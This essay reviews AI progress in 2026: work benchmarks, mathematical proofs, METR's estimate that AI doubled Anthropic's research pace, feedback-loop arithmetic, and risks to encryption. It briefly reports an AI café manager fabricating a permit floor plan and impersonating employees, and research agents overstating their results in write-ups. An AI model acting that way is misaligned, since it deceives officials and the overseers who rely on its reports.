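AI did very well at short pieces of office work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks written by experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals' own answers about 40 per cent of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. The graders were people in 2025 and AI in 2026, which may have favoured the newer models, but less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers. No program can reliably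 mark a financial plan right or wrong, so AI's rapid improvement extends beyond tasks that a program can check.

Models did much worse at whole jobs. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. The amount models finished with rose from about $1,000 to around $10,000 in the year to July, but the benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which covers a month's work in fields such as product management, Fable met every requirement in about 3 per cent of tasks.

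The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, twice impersonated employees while trying to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses are weaker evidence of the AI's limits than mistakes like the egg order. Perhaps the closest example to planning a wedding comes from a project called the AI Village, whose models organised a live event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

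Wiblin concludes that models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy tasks, and that nobody knows whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is growing or shrinking. A 20 per cent improvement at running cafés doesn't mean the same thing as a 20 per cent improvement at proving theorems. The July results may also be out of date. By November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) was describing AI that completes entire remote-work projects without help, though this is an analyst's summary and much weaker evidence than a running test.

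Running a café is harder for AI than proving theorems, plausibly because the effects of a bad decision about suppliers may show up only weeks later, mixed with the effects of everything else. But a simulated business produces a score quickly, and as often as developers like. If simulations become realistic enough, developers can train on them much as they train on mathematics, and some of today's messy tasks will become checkable. Williams's boundary may therefore move, at a speed that depends on how hard it is to build a good simulation.

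### Uneven ability within mathematics

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, explained on an Epoch AI podcast why AI might stay uneven even within mathematics. Litt thinks of research ability as many different skills. Strong mathematicians often can't prove one another's theorems, and models likewise have their own strengths and weaknesses. At the time, models were very good at proving inequalities, where it helps to write code and examples are plentiful. Litt's impression was that in algebraic geometry they looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two.

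Litt also argued that this weakness doesn't show in test scores. A person who doesn't know a useful lemma has to work out that it might exist, which takes reasoning, but a model that has memorised the literature can recall it. Epoch's researchers had noticed something similar in FrontierMath. Google's Gemini did worse on problems that needed more background knowledge or longer calculations, but it made no difference how much creativity a problem was supposed to need.

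Litt also argued that people get to know a new mathematical object by playing with it for months. A model can read a paper about the object, but it would need new training to know it the same way, and that would cost far more than asking a person.

Litt put the chance that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15 per cent, and predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize problem on its own in that time. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than eight months later. Unless people contributed more to that proof than the company has said, the prediction was wrong. A person did help with the Riemann proof, but it was in number theory, where Litt had called the models "just not that good". Differences between branches of mathematics have mattered less than Litt expected.

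Another kind of unevenness has been more persistent. Astra's results on the unsolved Erdős problems were close to all or nothing, and METR's rule of thumb for software is similar. When a model's average success rate across a set of tasks is 50%, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A model with a high average may therefore be unable to do some tasks at all, even when they look no harder to people than the others.

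Litt did not think mathematics was special. The biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do anything that takes a person six months, and Litt expected them to overcome it in mathematics and software at about the same time. By that reasoning, the proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI will soon manage long projects in other fields too. But those proofs may have depended on a way around the obstacle that exists only in mathematics and a few similar fields. Lean lets a team of agents split an enormous proof into small pieces and check each one separately, but nobody can check a project such as a wedding that way before it happens.

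### Proving theorems and originating concepts

When Epoch's hosts asked what would be a sign of real research ability, Litt named an interesting new definition, a good question or conjecture, a new theory, or a technique with no obvious precursor. Some sceptics of short timelines go further and argue that proving unproved theorems is too broad a category to be good evidence of general intelligence. They say that some theorems can be proved by a great deal of symbolic work, and that a system that gets better at this work may be no closer to doing everything else. In their view, inventing a concept that mathematicians then find worth using would be much better evidence.

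Proving theorems is different from forming new concepts. Before anyone could prove theorems about groups, somebody had to notice that rotating a square and shuffling a pack of cards share a structure, and that it deserved a name. A system trying to prove a theorem has a target and a way to tell when it has reached it, but the value of a concept shows only in what people later do with it. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams makes the same point about questions. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, and there would be an answer, but hardly anyone would want it.

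The argument has two problems. Some new concepts are also easy to come up with, so concepts may vary in difficulty as much as theorems do. And an AI could do a lot of damage, or speed up a lot of research, using only concepts people already have, so even if the argument is right about general intelligence, it doesn't show that theorem-proving AI is harmless.

The results of 2026 show that AI can do more than carry out routine steps, which refutes the simplest version of the sceptics' view. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to prove an Erdős conjecture by a method that no person had thought of. Experts believe the method may have other uses. Moshkovitz's verdict that the Unique Games proof uses a completely new construction is stronger evidence, since specialists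 had worked on that conjecture for years. Both the method and the construction come close to what Litt meant by a new technique.

Even when AI finds a new technique, it does so in pursuit of a goal that somebody else chose. People had stated all the famous conjectures that AI settled in 2026, most of them decades earlier. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof combines operations that people had defined long before. Alpöge calls one of the two ideas behind it "new and shocking", but doesn't say in the announcement whether it came from a person or a model. Kai Williams thinks the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

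Mathematicians may be able to tell fairly soon whether AI can originate concepts, now that they have Anthropic's much shorter version of the proof. If they begin to build theories on definitions from AI proofs, the sceptics will have the evidence they asked for. If after a year or two they have found only clever combinations of existing tools, the sceptics will have a better case that proving theorems and originating concepts are separate abilities, even though AI will have proved the Riemann hypothesis.

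## Does ability in mathematics speed up AI research?

Ability in mathematics would change the risk from AI rapidly only if it carried over to AI research. An AI that could prove any theorem but do nothing else would not speed up AI development. Better AI research, however, produces models that are better at many things at once, including work that no program can check, and those models could in turn improve the research. Häggström thinks this loop, called recursive self-improvement, could start within months. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid such a loop without human oversight, because they are still uncertain about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

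Using AI to speed up AI research doesn't necessarily make progress keep accelerating. If AI makes researchers 10 per cent faster and later models add nothing to that speedup, progress becomes slightly faster and stays at that pace. Rapid change requires a large speedup that grows from one model to the next.

### Four kinds of work

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model with less computing power. The researcher has to pick an idea that is likely to work, which requires research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Theory may help predict what the idea will do. Then somebody has to write the code, test the idea on small models and, if the results look good, try it on a large one.

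Theory is the part of AI research closest to proving theorems, and sometimes it consists of proving them. The 42-year-old question that Ryu settled with ChatGPT was about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which is related to the methods that train neural networks. The full result is that the method always converges to a single answer. This did not make the method faster, and it applies to smooth, bowl-shaped problems, which do not include training a language model. AI theory also tends to explain successes after they happen. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments that Google researchers published in 2017, not from a theorem. A superhuman prover may therefore speed up the part of AI research that currently matters least, though theory would matter more if the prover made it good enough to replace some experiments.

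Coding also resembles mathematics in that companies can train models on both by much the same method, but the results are still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) takes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

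Faster coding also helps only until another part of the work becomes the bottleneck. If half of a project is coding and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant, free coding could at most double output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes this point about strict bottlenecks, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. OpenAI's charts may show such a bottleneck. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads them as showing that lines of code per contributor rose about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Much of the extra code evidently did not lead to more experiments.

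Experiments have less in common with proofs. A failed experiment can waste a training run, which takes more computing than writing a failed proof. Experimental results are also less conclusive than Lean's check of a proof. A trick that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

Research taste is the skill furthest from anything Lean can check. METR tested something like it for a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical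 arguments. These were only two tasks, but the same models were improving exponentially at work that a program can mark.

The companies seem to divide the work accordingly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. By Udinmwen's account, two months later OpenAI's agents completed without help only 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so the system evidently doesn't always succeed at tasks that would take a few days.

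### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on it. They saw internal benchmark scores, the computing used for training, staff numbers and records of AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free use of its models for the analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

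Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks varies, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4.

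Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the pace before or after it. The unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's share was about 80 per cent by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they now tried far more of them. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although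 researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

Outsiders can't check most of this, so the public has to rely on one small team's judgement about one company. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the team had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of how fast training methods had improved and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. This is plausible and, if true, suggests that the redacted evidence contains something worth copying.

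Anthropic's models could have started improving faster without AI doing much of the research. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short notes on the forum LessWrong, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing the research. Anthropic's models show one similar change about a year later, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

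The size of the effect makes this believable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A company that adopts such a method late will appear to speed up. A late start should give a faster but roughly constant pace, whereas help from AI should make the pace rise further as the AI improves. One year of data is too short to tell the two explanations apart, and most of the evidence METR used to settle on 80 per cent is redacted.

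### What OpenAI's data add

If AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. Grendel1209 argues that none is visible, because the number of experiments at OpenAI hardly rose even though its staff used vastly more AI, and takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion.

Pretraining loss points the other way. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, plots the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on a fixed sample from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Late adoption of reinforcement learning can't explain this, because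 reinforcement learning comes after pretraining.

Other things can explain the steep fall in loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to make this first stage of training work at a larger scale. Once the company fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power at once. On that account, the steep fall is a catch-up and will end. The general capability indexes also show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

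So OpenAI's data neither confirm nor rule out METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI has probably made AI research noticeably faster at Anthropic, but a factor of two is much less certain than you would expect from how often people repeat it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI's work on AI research rather than extra computing or some other input.

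Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just under 2 and calling a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

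In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Because the policy counts expectations, the company can meet the threshold without measuring a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

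Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy compares the present rate of progress with the fastest earlier rate, so comparing it with a slow period would exaggerate how far the company is past the threshold.

Neither part of the threshold mentions mathematics. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of the same year covered weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misaligned AI. Neither framework had a threshold for mathematics as such, though companies revise these documents often. Under rules like these, an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would cross a threshold only if it revealed or produced an ability on the list.

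### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra's argument starts from the two sources of progress, more computing and better methods. Tripling both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods gives the same result as using nine times the computing. Because the two gains multiply, their growth rates add.

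If growth in computing supplies a fraction *c* of the normal rate of AI progress, software, meaning better methods, supplies the other 1 − *c*. For the overall rate to double while computing grows as before, software has to supply 2 − *c* times the normal overall rate. Software progress must therefore speed up by a factor of (2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which is 2.5 if computing normally supplies a third of progress and 3 if it supplies half.

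Developing better methods takes computing for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two count equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing, four times the labour would then give only twice the progress. A 2.5-fold speed-up in software would need 2.5², or about six times the labour, and a threefold speed-up would need nine times. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work researchers get done in a given time.

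The same arithmetic works for the other ends of METR's range, if AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace of progress | Share normally due to computing | Pace of software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | one third | 1.45 times | 2 |
| 2 times | one third | 2.5 times | 6 |
| 2 times | one half | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | one third | 4 times | 16 |

The size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain, so Cotra assumes a software speed-up of two to three times and calculates a labour uplift of four to nine times.

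This is the uplift needed when progress first doubles. Sustaining that pace takes more uplift, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Companies normally offset this by hiring people and buying computers. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, but the number of people still grows at the old rate, so AI has to make up the difference.

Suppose research effort must normally double every year to keep software improving at a steady pace. If software improves 2.5 times as fast, after three months researchers face the difficulties they would otherwise have met after seven and a half months. If labour and computing again count equally, they need about 1.7 times as much labour as the simple calculation gave, which raises the required uplift from six to roughly ten. After a full year at that pace, it would be about fifty. Cotra estimates that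 the uplift Anthropic needs today is also around ten, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher having ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. That is much more useful than a team of ten people, who have to divide the work and explain it to one another.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, putting the uplift from the best internal model at about twelve on average. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at judging such things. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.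 The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their own speed.

The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for two thirds of software progress instead of half, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need only a fourfold uplift. If it counted for one third, the speed-up would need a sixteenfold uplift. Cotra reaches the tenfold figure by working backwards from METR's estimate, so the figure is not independent evidence for that estimate. If Anthropic's speed-up came largely from adopting reinforcement learning late, the real uplift could be far smaller.

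### AI on its own

AI can greatly help the people who work with it and still be poor at research without them. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

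Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Lean prevents this in formal proofs by rejecting a proof that does not establish the theorem. In AI research, somebody has to read the write-up sceptically and perhaps repeat the experiments, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar pattern. They gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents fell short in deciding what the experiments should test and what conclusions to draw from them, at least by those researchers' standards.

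These are small studies. Epoch used one task, and Kirgis and colleagues used two. The models they tested also came before the ones that proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Sol failed at AI research, but it also solved none of Epoch's open Erdős problems. The results would be stronger evidence on this question if a model that could solve such problems still failed to invent a training method.

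Forecasters have given particular weight to AI's performance on long, open-ended projects. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the median estimate would be 20.5 per cent among the experts and 18 per cent among the superforecasters. Beating people at day-long tasks would hardly change their estimates, because many already expected that by 2027. In the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, AI was still some way from beating people at open-ended work.

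If METR is right about Anthropic, though, AI can double the pace of progress without passing any such test. METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. People can supply the research taste while AI does most of the rest, so research can become much faster well before it is automated.

### Bottlenecks in the loop

Even if AI research has sped up, it may not keep speeding up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models do more research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort, and more effort leads to better models. If any link is weak enough, AI improves AI without causing runaway progress.

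Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the case that better models lead to more labour, since a moderate improvement in the models seems to have greatly increased the work they could do. The case that more labour leads to more total effort is only a little stronger. Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra computing, and a doubling at Anthropic would refute that. But computing could still become the bottleneck later, when researchers have ten times as many ideas to test and too few machines to test them. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, which are expensive to train however much labour is available.

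A fixed delay can strongly limit how much AI research speeds up. Suppose the first model takes ten months of research and two months of training, and each generation halves the research time but not the training time. The waits between models are then 12 months, 7, 4.5, 3.25 and so on, approaching two months but never falling below it. Without the training time, the waits would keep halving, and in theory infinitely many generations would fit into 20 months. In practice, developers could shorten training by buying more computers or accepting a smaller model, so the limit is less strict than in this example.

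Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reads the finding the same way but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Without that analysis, outsiders can't tell whether METR examined the computing limit Davidson describes and found it distant, or merely saw no sign of it yet.

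Davidson concludes that the evidence favours a self-accelerating loop but "still could go either way". Even without such a loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster, and doubts that society could cope with that pace.

### Mathematics or coding?

METR's assessment doesn't isolate mathematics. METR compared Anthropic's pace before and after October 2025, and that comparison can't separate help with proofs from help with code, writing or data analysis. The index also combines results from many benchmarks.

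The limited evidence favours coding as the main cause. Anthropic's progress sped up from late 2025, but in May 2026 its models were still weaker at mathematics than expected from their general scores. OpenAI has the stronger record in mathematics, but its acceleration is harder to see. The one mechanism that an Anthropic researcher described to METR was setting up experiments faster, which mostly involves writing code. Claude became much better at mathematics during 2026, so mathematics may have contributed more by October than it did at the start. Anthropic could help settle this by recording which tasks its researchers give to Claude and how much time each kind saves.

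If AI speeds up AI research mainly through its coding ability, a model that became twice as good at proving theorems but no better at anything else might hardly speed up that research.

### Has new mathematics made AI cheaper?

AI could also speed up its own development by discovering a theorem or algorithm that developers then use. Two results from OpenAI's October release look like candidates. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI's models found slightly faster algorithms for multiplying very large whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into the frequencies it contains. The standard method for transforming a signal of *n* points takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, as did the best method previously known for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers. In a note on the multiplication result, the mathematician David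 Harvey wrote that many people had believed *n* log *n* to be the best possible.

On 24 November OpenAI went further and proved how fast the Fourier transform can be in the standard model, which counts only simple arithmetic operations. As Andreas Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the minimum number of operations is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. For a signal of a million points, log *n* (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. In theory, replacing log *n* with its square root therefore reduces the number of operations by a factor of more than four.

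But the formula leaves out a constant. If each step of the new method took ten times as many operations as a step of the old one, the new method would need about 45 operations per point, compared with 20 for the old one. It would need fewer operations only if the square root of log *n* exceeded 10. The signal would then have more than 2^100 points, or about 10^30, which is more than any computer could store. The count also leaves out the time a chip spends moving data, which often matters more than the arithmetic.

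Multiplication shows how wide this gap can be. In 2019 Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found the first method that multiplies *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* steps. This was an important theorem, but nobody uses the method to multiply. Their proof applies it only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even a practical version of either result would do little for AI. Most of a language model's computing consists of multiplying tables of short numbers, often with 16 binary digits or fewer. Language models rarely use a Fourier transform and never multiply numbers with millions of digits.

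Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had produced gains in both mathematics and engineering. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips, which made one part of the training software for Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent. The improvement on the 1969 method was more famous, but the saving in training time came from ordinary engineering. Halving the training time would take about seventy successive savings of that size.

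The largest gains would probably come from better training methods, which companies have strong reasons to keep secret. METR had seen no change of pace by August in the public contest to train a small language model. But Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. No published theorem by an AI has yet made the leading models noticeably cheaper to train or run.

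## What dangers follow directly from better mathematics?

A new algorithm could do harm most directly by breaking encryption, whether or not AI gets better at anything else. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that encryption protects bank logins, private calls and electricity grids. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly.

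### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Multiplying 71 by 83 takes a few seconds on paper. Finding the two primes from 5,893 takes longer, because you have to try one divisor after another. The difference grows enormously as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no ordinary computer using any published method could recover them from the product in a lifetime.

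RSA, one of the two main systems on the web, relies on this difference. A bank publishes the product, anyone can use it to scramble a message to the bank, and only someone who knows the two primes can unscramble it. The other main system, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and seems hard in the other.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the question, because factoring is probably not among the hardest problems in NP. The main evidence is that very able people have tried for decades to solve both problems and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, called the assumption that such problems are hard shaky and argued that AI might break it. Since then AI has solved problems that people had failed to solve for far longer, so a long record of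 human failure is now weaker evidence that a problem is hard. After OpenAI's October release, Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quoted a security expert at Johns Hopkins University as saying "We might lose public key cryptography", which includes both systems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not weaken RSA, even though RSA uses primes. The hypothesis helps mathematicians estimate that there are about 780 primes below 6,000, but it doesn't help them find the two that multiply to 5,893. Attackers also didn't have to wait for the proof, because they could already run algorithms that rely on the hypothesis and check any factors they got by multiplying. The methods in the proof might conceivably help with factoring one day, but that would be a separate discovery.

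A software bug usually affects one program, and its maintainers can often fix it within days, but a fast way to factor large numbers would defeat every program that uses RSA, including those with no bugs. Updating those programs wouldn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for 20 years. A record sent just before the change must stay secret until 25 years from today, and an attack discovered at any time before then could expose it.

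Replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography is slow. Cryptographers have known since the mid-1990s that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could break both. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London says that work on standards for a replacement began only in the middle of the last decade, and that the first ones came out in the past couple of years. Organisations then have to find every place where they use the old systems, and some will need new hardware. An American executive order in June gave government agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

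### Anthropic's lattice papers

The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American standards for civilian cryptography, chose two main systems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To save time and space, both use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity might help an attacker.

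On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models, with proofs in Lean. One describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices built from structured blocks. When the number of blocks is fixed and the size of each block, *n*, grows, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than experts had thought possible. If an older attack takes 2*ⁿ* steps, doubling *n* doubles the exponent. In the new attack the exponent grows roughly with the square of log *n*, so raising *n* from 256 to 512 increases it by only about 27 per cent (from 8² to 9²).

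As with multiplying very large numbers, this theoretical advantage does not carry over to the systems in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, studied the results for two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by adding blocks. At that size, the new attack needs vastly more computing than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions.

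The panel expects people to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It recommends moving to the new standards anyway, since a far smaller quantum computer would break the old systems. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining systems that rely on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. NIST had already picked a backup, HQC, that doesn't use lattices (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to the new standards and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

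The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use but may give attackers less structure to exploit. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack on the mainstream unstructured systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Lean can check a proof that an attack works, but nobody can yet prove that no attack exists, because such a proof would also settle P versus NP. People therefore still have to judge security by failed attacks, and a failed attack by a strong AI may soon be stronger evidence than one by people. The panel asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

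AI had already found weaknesses in other proposed systems. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature system that NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128-bit strength, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June. No software in use was affected, and finding such a flaw before anyone relies on the system makes people safer.

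Models from other developers besides Anthropic also have this skill. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) tested five models, including one that anybody can download. Each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the systems with known practical attacks, as well as between 6 and 12 full-strength systems with no known practical attack. Pure theory has also contributed to attacks. According to CIRG, an OpenAI result that refuted a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take has led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

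### The discoveries nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but warned that an ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems has "real implications" for cryptographic systems.

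The NSA's notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the attack still needs improvement, or needs equipment that few people have.

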